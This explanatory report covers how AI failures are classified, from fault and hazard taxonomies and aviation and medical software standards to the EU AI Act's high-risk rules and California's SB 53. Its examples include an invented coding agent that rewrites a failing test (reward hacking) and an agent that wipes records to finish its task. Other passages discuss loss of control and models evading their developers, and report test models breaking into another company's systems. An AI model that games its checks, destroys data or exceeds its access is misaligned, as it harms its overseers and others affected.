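# Classifying engineering faults and catastrophic threats in AI governance

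## Faults, hazards and catastrophes: what is being classified

AI governance is the work that companies, standards bodies and governments do to keep AI systems in check. Part of that work is classification, which means deciding what kind of problem has occurred when a system goes wrong. The classification determines who deals with the problem. A developer's engineers can fix a routine defect on their own, but a sign that a system could kill many people or slip out of its operators' control should be escalated, or passed up, to people with the authority to stop, investigate or regulate the system.

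In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and suggests drug doses. A nurse sees that it has recommended almost five times the right dose for a small child. The company behind the assistant can open a repair ticket and correct the tool in its next update, report the problem to a regulator, or switch the assistant off in every hospital that uses it. Switching it off needlessly would take a useful tool away from every ward, but if the company only opens a ticket, a busier nurse may miss another wrong dose before the tool is fixed. The company also has to choose early, probably before anyone knows why the dose was wrong.

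### Fault, error and failure

Suppose the engineers then find the reason. Some wards enter weights in pounds, and the line of code that converts them to kilograms multiplies by 2.2 instead of dividing. The system records a 44-pound child (20 kilograms) as weighing 97 kilograms.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) names each stage of such a mishap. The fault is the cause, here the wrong line of code. The error is the part of the system's internal state that could lead to a failure, here the stored weight of 97 kilograms. The failure is the event in which the system departs from correct service, here the display of the wrong dose on the nurse's screen. The sequence can stop at any stage. The fault lies dormant, perhaps for years, as long as every ward enters weights in kilograms. If another program overwrites the stored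 weight before the assistant calculates a dose, the error disappears and no failure follows.

Khlaaf (2023) warns in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that standards do not use "error" and "fault" consistently. The paper follows an international standard in which "error" can also mean the human mistake that introduces a fault into the software. In either usage, a fault is a flaw in design, code, data, training or configuration that can make a system fail, and it exists before any failure occurs.

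Such flaws are harder to identify in AI systems. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts weaknesses in algorithms, model design and data quality as faults, and counts both text with the wrong meaning and an unreachable service as failures. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Many of their faults cause no obvious failure, because weak error handling and sparse logs make simple coding mistakes hard to diagnose.

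People sometimes disagree about whether a failure has occurred. A system can meet its specification exactly and still do something its users find unacceptable, and Avizienis and colleagues accept that people may recognise this as a failure only from its consequences. A chatbot that gives advice on any subject has hardly any specification to check against.

### Hazard, risk and threat

The terms "fault" and "failure" describe the system. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not harm has followed. Assessors rate its severity (how bad the harm would be) and its likelihood, which together make up the risk. In Khlaaf's example, a language model gives answers biased against some groups. The severity is "critical", since the answers could contribute to injuries to several people, and the likelihood is "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in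 ten.

Likelihood is difficult to assess for software. Hardware parts break at random, at rates that engineers can measure. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, meaning each has a definite cause that only a change to the design, or something like it, will remove. The dosing assistant, for example, will get every weight in pounds wrong in every hospital that runs that version.

The word "threat" comes from security, where it means an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, often caused by an adversary. Security engineers protect a system from its surroundings, while safety engineers keep it from harming what is around it. An AI agent that can break into computers concerns both fields. For example, models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

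A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and with what result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind builds threat models for deliberate misuse. Its staff ask what kinds of people might try to do severe harm, what the AI system can do, how those people would use it, and how much damage would result. The developer uses the answers to decide which abilities to test the system for.

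### Two questions: what caused it, and how bad is it?

"Engineering fault" describes a problem's cause and "catastrophic" describes its consequences, so a problem can be both, just as a fire can be both electrical and fatal.

The older engineering literature classified faults and catastrophes separately. Avizienis and colleagues sort faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arose inside or outside the system and whether anyone meant harm by it. They grade the amount of damage separately, as a property of failures: a minor failure does about as much harm as the working service does good, and a catastrophic one does orders of magnitude more. Their scheme treats an attack as a malicious fault from outside the system. An attack usually needs a weakness within the system to succeed, typically an ordinary programming mistake.

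In engineering fault classification, whether a failure is "catastrophic" depends on what the system is for, so a dosing assistant's failure would be catastrophic if it killed a single child. In AI policy, "catastrophic" refers to mass harm. Laws set different thresholds for it; California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Among causes, the division that matters most to whoever has to prevent the harm is whether the cause adapts. A wrong line of code does not look for a way round its own repair. An attacker does, and so may a capable AI agent that tries other routes to its goal when one closes. Crossing the type of cause with the scale of harm gives four cells, each with an invented example:

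| | Limited harm | Mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary cause** | A shop's chatbot quotes last year's prices because nobody updated its data. | An update carries the pounds-and-kilograms mistake to thousands of hospitals overnight, and hundreds of patients die. |
| **Adaptive cause** | A coding agent cannot repair a program, so it rewrites the test that the program keeps failing. | An attacker uses AI to try one way after another into a region's water-treatment controls, gets in, and thousands of people fall seriously ill. |

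The rows differ in how much a repair accomplishes. Once engineers correct the conversion, that problem is solved, and tests with realistic weights would have exposed it. When the cause is an attacker or agent that can adapt, a test shows only what it tried on that occasion. Largely for this reason, Shah and colleagues group risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary. They argue that testing and other standard safety practices can drastically reduce risks that have no adversary.

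The columns differ in whether people can wait for a problem to happen and learn from it. A shop, for example, can wait for complaints about its prices. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe harms because nobody can wait for those to happen before deciding how to prevent them.

A real case can fit more than one cell. The coding agent's habit may have begun with an ordinary fault in training, a scoring rule that rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means. (Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.) But by the time the agent edits the test, it is looking for a way around it. Two engineers could therefore agree on every fact and still put the case in different rows.

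### Accident, misuse and misalignment

People also sort AI harms by whose intention, if anyone's, was behind them. Suppose an AI agent wipes a company's customer records. If it mistook them for duplicates, the loss is an accident, which Shah and colleagues call a mistake. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. If a resentful employee told the agent to wipe the records, this is misuse. If the agent wiped them because an empty database was the quickest way to finish its task, even though it had the information that nobody wanted them gone, this is misalignment, which means behaviour that goes against the intent of the developer or user with no ill-intentioned person behind it.

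The deletion may look the same in all three cases. The accident differs from the misalignment in what the agent "knew", a word that Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It covers a bias that training has instilled as a kind of instinct, as well as harm that the system makes no attempt to hide. An investigator therefore does not have to prove deceit, but misalignment becomes harder to distinguish from honest mistakes. They also name a fourth area, structural risks, in which harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one is at fault. They say that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

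*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment whose advisers came from more than 30 countries and international organisations, instead divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category includes both everyday unreliability and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The agent that mistook the records for duplicates and the agent that wiped them anyway therefore belong to the same category in this scheme but to different categories in the other. Counting "malfunctions" under the two schemes will give different totals for the same events.

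Khlaaf has a more basic objection to sorting by intent. A system can do exactly what its makers wanted and still hurt people, and safety engineers have always treated such harm as their responsibility. On this argument, developers who define safety as a system doing what they intended exempt themselves from the harder part of safety work.

### Harm that happened and harm that could have

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to give countries a shared vocabulary based on harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and builds its definitions on the distinction between actual and potential harm.

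An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves more severe harm of these kinds, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a whole society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

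An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards, so their term is a little wider than the engineers' "condition".

The dosing assistant can move through all of these categories without any change to its code. The faulty line is a serious hazard from the day it ships because it could plausibly kill someone, and it remains one when the nurse catches the wrong dose. If a child falls ill, that is an incident, and if the child dies, it is a serious incident. If overdoses across a region overwhelm its hospitals, the same line of code has caused a disaster.

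The word "plausibly" is the weak point because it specifies no probability. With enough imagination, someone can describe how almost any flaw in a capable system might injure a person. Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. They allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one, but someone who reports a single small event is badly placed to recognize the cumulative effect.

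A year later, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turned the definitions into a reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Two of the mandatory items are severity, which ranges from hazard to disaster, and the AI system's link to the event. Options for the link include direct cause (a self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes), failure to act (a fraud detector misses suspicious payments), misuse and human error. The form therefore records cause and consequence separately, as the grid does. But it has no option for a system that acts against its developer's intent. A case of misalignment would have to go under "direct cause", which the form describes as a malfunction or erroneous output, or under "other".

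### Before use and after an event

Classification happens at two points in a system's life. Before anyone uses the system, regulators and developers classify it to determine which rules apply. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so they rely on its purpose, what tests show it can do, and threat models. After an event, classification determines who must be told, based on logs, the damage and an initial guess at the cause.

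The OECD has separate tools for classifying AI systems and AI incidents. Its 2022 framework for AI systems describes a system by 37 criteria, such as its sector, data and degree of autonomy. Perset and colleagues explain that the incident form reuses the framework's headings and adds new ones for the harm and the event.

A system's risk class may not match the severity of the incidents it causes. A medical assistant under strict rules may produce only minor spelling errors, while a general chatbot not classed as medical could persuade a user to take an overdose. Yet how a system is classified often determines how its incidents are handled, because lawmakers tend to attach reporting duties to particular classes of system or developer. If a system is put in the wrong class, nobody may be obliged to report an accident it causes.

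People who accept all of these terms still disagree about how much faults and catastrophic threats differ. Some hold that AI failures, including the worst, are ordinary engineering problems. Others see catastrophic threats as a separate class that needs its own rules, and a third group places both on a single scale. Their dispute depends on what evidence distinguishes a fault from a threat, whether reporting laws cover the right incidents, and whether misclassification misdirects oversight.

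## Classification by use: safety standards and the EU's high-risk list

Safety engineers were classifying software long before anyone regulated AI. They consider what the software is for and what the worst result would be if it failed, then assign a grade that determines how much work the developers must do before anyone relies on the software. The EU's AI Act also starts from use, but its grades are much coarser.

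### Grading software by its worst failure

Civil aviation has one of the most detailed schemes. For each function of an aircraft, such as measuring airspeed or lowering the landing gear, engineers work out what would happen to the people on board if it stopped or malfunctioned. They call each outcome a failure condition and put it in one of five categories. They then assign the software behind the function a matching level, from A to E. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, sets a number of objectives for each level.

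| Failure condition | Typical result | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | A much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
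| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | A film stops playing in the cabin | No limit | E | 0 |

The level depends on the software's function, so the same code can have different levels in different places. A program that draws a map is level E on a passenger's seat-back screen and much higher on the pilots' navigation display. Aviation engineers choose the category by the consequences of a failure, whatever its cause, so each category corresponds to a column in the grid of causes and consequences.

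Many factories and chemical plants follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest, specify how much a safety system must reduce an existing risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would burst it once every ten years if nothing intervened, and the owners will tolerate at most one burst every 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve may then fail at most once in every 500 emergencies. That requires SIL 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. The required level therefore depends on how often the danger arises as well as on its severity, which affects how many bursts the owners will tolerate.

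IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, is simpler. Software is class A if its failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Under a 2015 amendment, developers must assume that the software will fail and consider only the harm that could result. The hospital dosing assistant would be class C. Its maker could argue for a lower class only by pointing to protection outside the software, such as a pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose.

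### What a higher grade requires

A program might raise the spoilers on an aircraft's wings after landing only if the wheels are spinning and the landing gear is carrying weight. At level C, testers must run every line of the program at least once, and a single test with both conditions true is enough. At level B, they must also test a case where the spoilers stay down, which takes a second test. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. For a decision that combines ten conditions, level B still needs only two tests, while level A needs at least eleven.

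Higher levels also demand more checking by people who did not write the software. Of the 71 objectives at level A, 30 require this independence, compared with 5 of the 62 at level C. IEC 61508 has a similar rule for the final safety assessment. An independent person can carry it out at SIL 1, but SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation. The standard also has tables showing how strongly it recommends each technique at each level. Formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, are highly recommended at SIL 4, but the standard makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1. The same tables advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

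Medical software of every class needs written requirements. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on each unit of the program, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. For the dosing assistant, someone would have had to write down how the program converts pounds to kilograms, and someone else would probably have noticed that it converted a child's weight of 44 pounds to 97 kilograms.

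### Why testing alone cannot show a rare failure rate

All these measures concern how people build and check the software. Another approach is to run the software for a long time and count the failures. This works well for modest targets, but for statistical reasons it is infeasible for a target of one failure in a billion hours.

Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). By convention, a tester who has seen no failures in that time rules out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/t.

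After 3,000 hours without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours would require 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 34 years, as long as nobody changed the software in the meantime. If a single failure occurred in t hours of testing, the upper bound on the rate would rise from about 3/t to about 4.7/t, and the test would have to run more than 50% longer.

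Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the test resembles real use. The dosing assistant, for example, goes wrong only in wards that use pounds. The formula works for doses as well as hours, so 30,000 correct doses would put the error rate below one in 10,000. But if all of those doses came from wards that use kilograms, they would provide no evidence about the error rate in wards that use pounds.

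Duplicating software does not help much either. Two hardware parts that fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, will rarely fail in the same hour, but two copies of one program share every fault and will make the same mistake on the same input.

Aviation regulators therefore do not ask developers to measure a failure rate for software. The one-in-a-billion target applies to the failure condition as a whole, and the software must be developed to a set level of rigour. No calculation shows that meeting the 71 objectives achieves the target. The assumption that it does rests on engineering judgement and aviation's safety record. It also depends on engineers correctly identifying the worst result of a failure, which Boeing failed to do for a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

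Lack of data may still be an obstacle for AI, even though a popular chatbot could have 3 billion conversations within weeks. Its developer may change the model several times a year. Someone also has to recognise each failure for it to count, and a wrong dose is easy to miss in a long, confidently worded answer.

### What the AI standards add

The older standards assume that developers can write down what software should do and then trace each requirement to the code that meets it. But a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can trace one of those numbers to a requirement. The network's code is mostly a short loop of arithmetic, and almost any input will run every line, so a single test can satisfy the level C rule.

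ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on using AI in safety systems, classifies AI technology by how well engineers can check it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no known methods provide enough assurance. A separate scale describes how the AI is used. A neural network that decides when to stop a factory press is at the top, and one that only advises on maintenance, with no connection to the press's controls, is at the bottom. For severity, the report relies on the classes in IEC 61508. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

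The broader AI standards are about how an organisation manages risk. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. ISO/IEC 23894 offers techniques for identifying, analysing and treating AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system with policies, assigned roles and continual improvement, and an outside auditor can certify that a company has one. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A companion profile applies it to generative AI and covers risks such as confabulation, which is confidently stated but false output.

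None of these three documents sets severity classes. Each leaves the organisation to decide what counts as severe and how much risk is acceptable. NIST advises developers to stop work safely when catastrophic risks are present, but it gives no threshold for "catastrophic". Two companies could follow the framework faithfully and still grade the same dosing assistant differently. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a process for grading risks, but it doesn't show that the grades are right.

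A government can set the grades itself, as Canada does for federal projects that automate decisions about people. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, officials must complete a questionnaire before a project starts running, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. Level I requires basic documentation, while Level IV, for decisions such as parole, requires external peer review and a person who can override the system while it is running.

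The EU meant to give companies something closer to an engineering standard. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

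### The four tiers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices in the top tier, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, which took effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

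The second tier is for high-risk systems, whose uses can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They are legal, but their providers (roughly, the companies that develop them and put them on the market) must meet a list of requirements. These include a risk management system, data quality controls, technical documentation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Providers must also report serious incidents.

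The third tier carries only transparency duties. A chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine, and viewers must know that a deepfake is artificial. Everything else, such as spam filters and AI in video games, falls in the minimal tier and has few or no obligations. The tiers can overlap: a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk, and the applicants must also know that they are talking to a machine.

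The Act's high-risk tier has no further grades. Software that guides a surgical robot and software that marks school exams must meet the same requirements, although an aviation engineer would put them several levels apart. Providers can adjust their effort through their own risk management, so the Act leaves them much of the grading that DO-178C sets out in five levels. The tier is also broader than the categories used in safety engineering because it includes harm to rights. An unfair exam mark injures nobody, so IEC 62304 would place the software behind it in the lowest class.

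### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act contains the test for a high-risk system. The European Commission was supposed to explain the test by 2 February 2026, according to a timeline from the law firm Arendt, but published only a draft, on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Regulators will probably still start from the draft guidelines.

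A system can become high-risk by either of two routes. The first, Article 6(1), covers regulated products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. It applies when the AI system is a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The dosing assistant would probably qualify, since EU medical-device law generally requires software that guides treatment to be assessed by an outside body. The Commission's draft interprets the assessment condition broadly, and the law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that it covers more products than many businesses had assumed.

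Amendments in 2026 may have the opposite effect. They require the Commission to adopt rules that can limit the Act's requirements for certain systems on the product route, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

The second route, Article 6(2), applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies only if it has one of the specific uses that the annex names within these areas. The Commission can add a use only through a formal legal act.

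Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider classifies the system before it goes on the market. Foreseeable misuse does not affect the classification, but the provider of a high-risk system must include it in risk management.

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still escape through Article 6(3), which lawyers call the filter. The system qualifies if it does at least one of the following:

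- performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a text;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

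The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The filter is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can overrule that judgment, and they can penalize the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

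If a system meets one of the conditions for exemption, nobody separately assesses how dangerous it is. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain. The filter therefore tests only the system's role in a decision, and a fault in an exempt system could still do damage. For example, a program that only spots duplicates could mistake one applicant's papers for another's and remove them.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

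Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, compares them with the employer's past hiring decisions, and gives the recruiter a list of the five best candidates, which the recruiter can ignore.

The first step is to check whether the software is an AI system. The Act's definition requires that it infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. A program that learns from past hiring decisions meets this requirement, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by date of birth probably does not.

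The candidate-ranking tool falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which names systems for recruiting or selecting people. The Commission uses almost exactly this tool as an example and classifies it as high-risk, because the ranking is a primary input to the recruiter's decision and the tool could rank candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower. The product route does not apply, because recruitment software is not a safety component or a regulated product. The tool is not a prohibited practice either, although a version that judged candidates' emotions from video interviews might be.

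The seller cannot use the filter, because the tool evaluates people's suitability for work from their personal data, which is profiling. Even without profiling, the tool would not meet any of the filter's conditions. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task, since the Commission excludes systems that attach a score or value judgement to the data. It is not preparatory either, because the tool makes a specific recommendation about each person. No human assessment exists yet for the tool to improve or compare with earlier ones.

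The recruiter's freedom to ignore the list does not change the tool's classification. In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A seller cannot lower the classification by adding an "approve" button. Splitting the tool into one module that reads applications and another that ranks them would not lower it either, because the Commission treats parts that together influence a decision as one system.

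Small changes in the use can still change the result. The European Commission's page of recruitment examples includes several tools that resemble this one:

| What the tool does | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Ranks self-employed workers for customers on an online platform | High-risk | The ranking affects who gets future work |
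| Ranks vacancies for a job-seeker | Not on the list | Only the job-seeker uses it and sees the results |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Checks past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymous data | Exempt | It looks only at completed decisions |

The first and third tools could run on the same model and contain the same faults. They differ in who uses the ranking and what that person can do to someone else with it. That is a sensible reason to classify them differently, but some of the other distinctions are weaker. For example, if the CV database gained a search function that listed the most suitable candidates first, it would be ranking people. The Commission seems unsure about this example, because it describes the database as performing a narrow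 procedural task but cites the part of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks.

Once the rules apply, the seller will have to meet all the high-risk requirements, and some organisations that use such tools will have duties too. Before they start using an Annex III system, certain users must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

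### The postponement

None of these requirements applies to the ranking tool yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Omnibus became applicable on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

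The guidelines are also still in draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. As of early December there is no sign of a final text, so the treatment of the ranking tool could still change, though a change to such a central example would be surprising.

Until December 2027, an employer can use the tool even if no one has tested it under the Act's high-risk rules. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but they mostly help an applicant who already suspects that something went wrong. A transitional rule in the Act also exempts many systems on the market before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly, so a tool that is never updated could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Public authorities have until August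 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

### One use and many uses

Grading by use is most useful for harms that nobody would report. If the ranking tool puts women slightly lower than equally qualified men, each rejected applicant sees only an ordinary rejection. Nothing has visibly failed, and no single decision is severe. This is standing harm, which continues at a low level across many people without a reportable event. A classification system that relies on incidents, or covers only mass deaths, will miss it. Under the high-risk tier, the provider has to examine the data and test the system before selling it, whether or not an incident has occurred.

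The method also works without knowledge of causes or probabilities, which are the hardest things to establish about AI. An aviation engineer can assign level A to a program without knowing what faults it contains, and a regulator can classify a hiring tool without understanding its neural network. They can do this because each system has a defined job. A spoiler controller, for example, can raise the spoilers at the wrong moment or fail to raise them, and an engineer can work out what happens in each case.

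A general-purpose model has no such list of failures. The same model might correct a student's spelling, suggest a drug dose, or act as an agent with access to a company's servers. If engineers graded it by its worst possible use, it would need the highest grade even for correcting spelling, but a grade based on its most common use would be far too low for a hospital. Level A methods would not work on it either, because nobody can write down its requirements.

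The Commission's draft would classify a general-purpose system by how its provider describes it. If a company presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising encourages them. A business that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool can itself become the provider, with all the provider's duties.

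This closes an obvious loophole and puts responsibility on the company that chose the dangerous use. But the classification depends on documents. If two companies sold the same model, the one with more careful brochures would escape the high-risk tier while the other would not, even though both copies could do the same damage in the hands of someone who ignores the brochure.

Some dangers do not come from any intended use. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were still being tested, and no description of their purpose would have included attacking another company. A list of uses has no category for such an event. Lists also lag behind more ordinary events. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission first reviewed the Act's lists in May 2026 and found no need for immediate changes to Annex III. It also identified a possible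 gap for AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images, which apps were already producing, and lawmakers filled it with the ninth prohibition.

The EU's legislators had already encountered the larger problem while negotiating the Act. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI only by tiers of risk. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Council and the Parliament then added a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities.

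## Classification by the catastrophe a model could cause

The chapter that EU legislators added to the AI Act starts from what a model can do, regardless of its intended use, as do California's frontier AI law and the largest developers' safety policies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, explains the reasoning in safety engineers' terms. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that ability is the hazard, the weapon's release is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. The same ability can also serve medical research, so the hazard may exist for years without an event to report.

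A regulator who wants to act before a catastrophe has to classify the hazard, which nobody can measure directly. The rules therefore rely on things that are easier to establish, such as the amount of computing used to build the model, the developer's revenue, the number of foreseeable deaths, or the model's test results.

### The EU's models with systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products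 that other companies build on the model, but the definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths.

Because a model's skills are judged against those of its best rivals, a model whose hacking skills put it at the frontier this year may fall behind next year. Its skills will then no longer count as high-impact, although they are as dangerous as before. In practice, a fixed numerical threshold determines most classifications.

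The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, which is just under the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

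A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Providers must test models in this class, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

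A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. As Chin notes, it lists four systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to satisfy both the Code and California's law, describes them roughly as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN):** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier to bring about, or more damaging.
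- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort people's behaviour strategically, for instance to interfere in an election.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

The Code also expects providers to look for other systemic risks, so the list is a minimum. But the list has no entry for ordinary mistakes. If a hospital's dosing assistant ran on a model with systemic risk and its errors caused thousands of overdoses, the overdoses would fit none of the four listed risks.

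### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the act, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach California's threshold.

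Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report on it, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. The state requires the developer to choose and explain its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and does not define any such capability itself.

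The law does define catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
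- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition combines the cause and the scale of the harm, which engineers classify separately. If the dosing assistant's conversion mistake killed hundreds of patients, the deaths would pass the casualty threshold, but the assistant would have neither helped with a weapon nor escaped anyone's control. Even if it dispensed the drugs with nobody watching, a prosecutor would struggle to call a faulty conversion murder or assault. SB 53 mostly leaves such cases, the "ordinary cause, mass harm" cell of the grid, to other laws.

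The definition also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so an incident that reduced a company's market value by $2 billion would not qualify on that ground alone.

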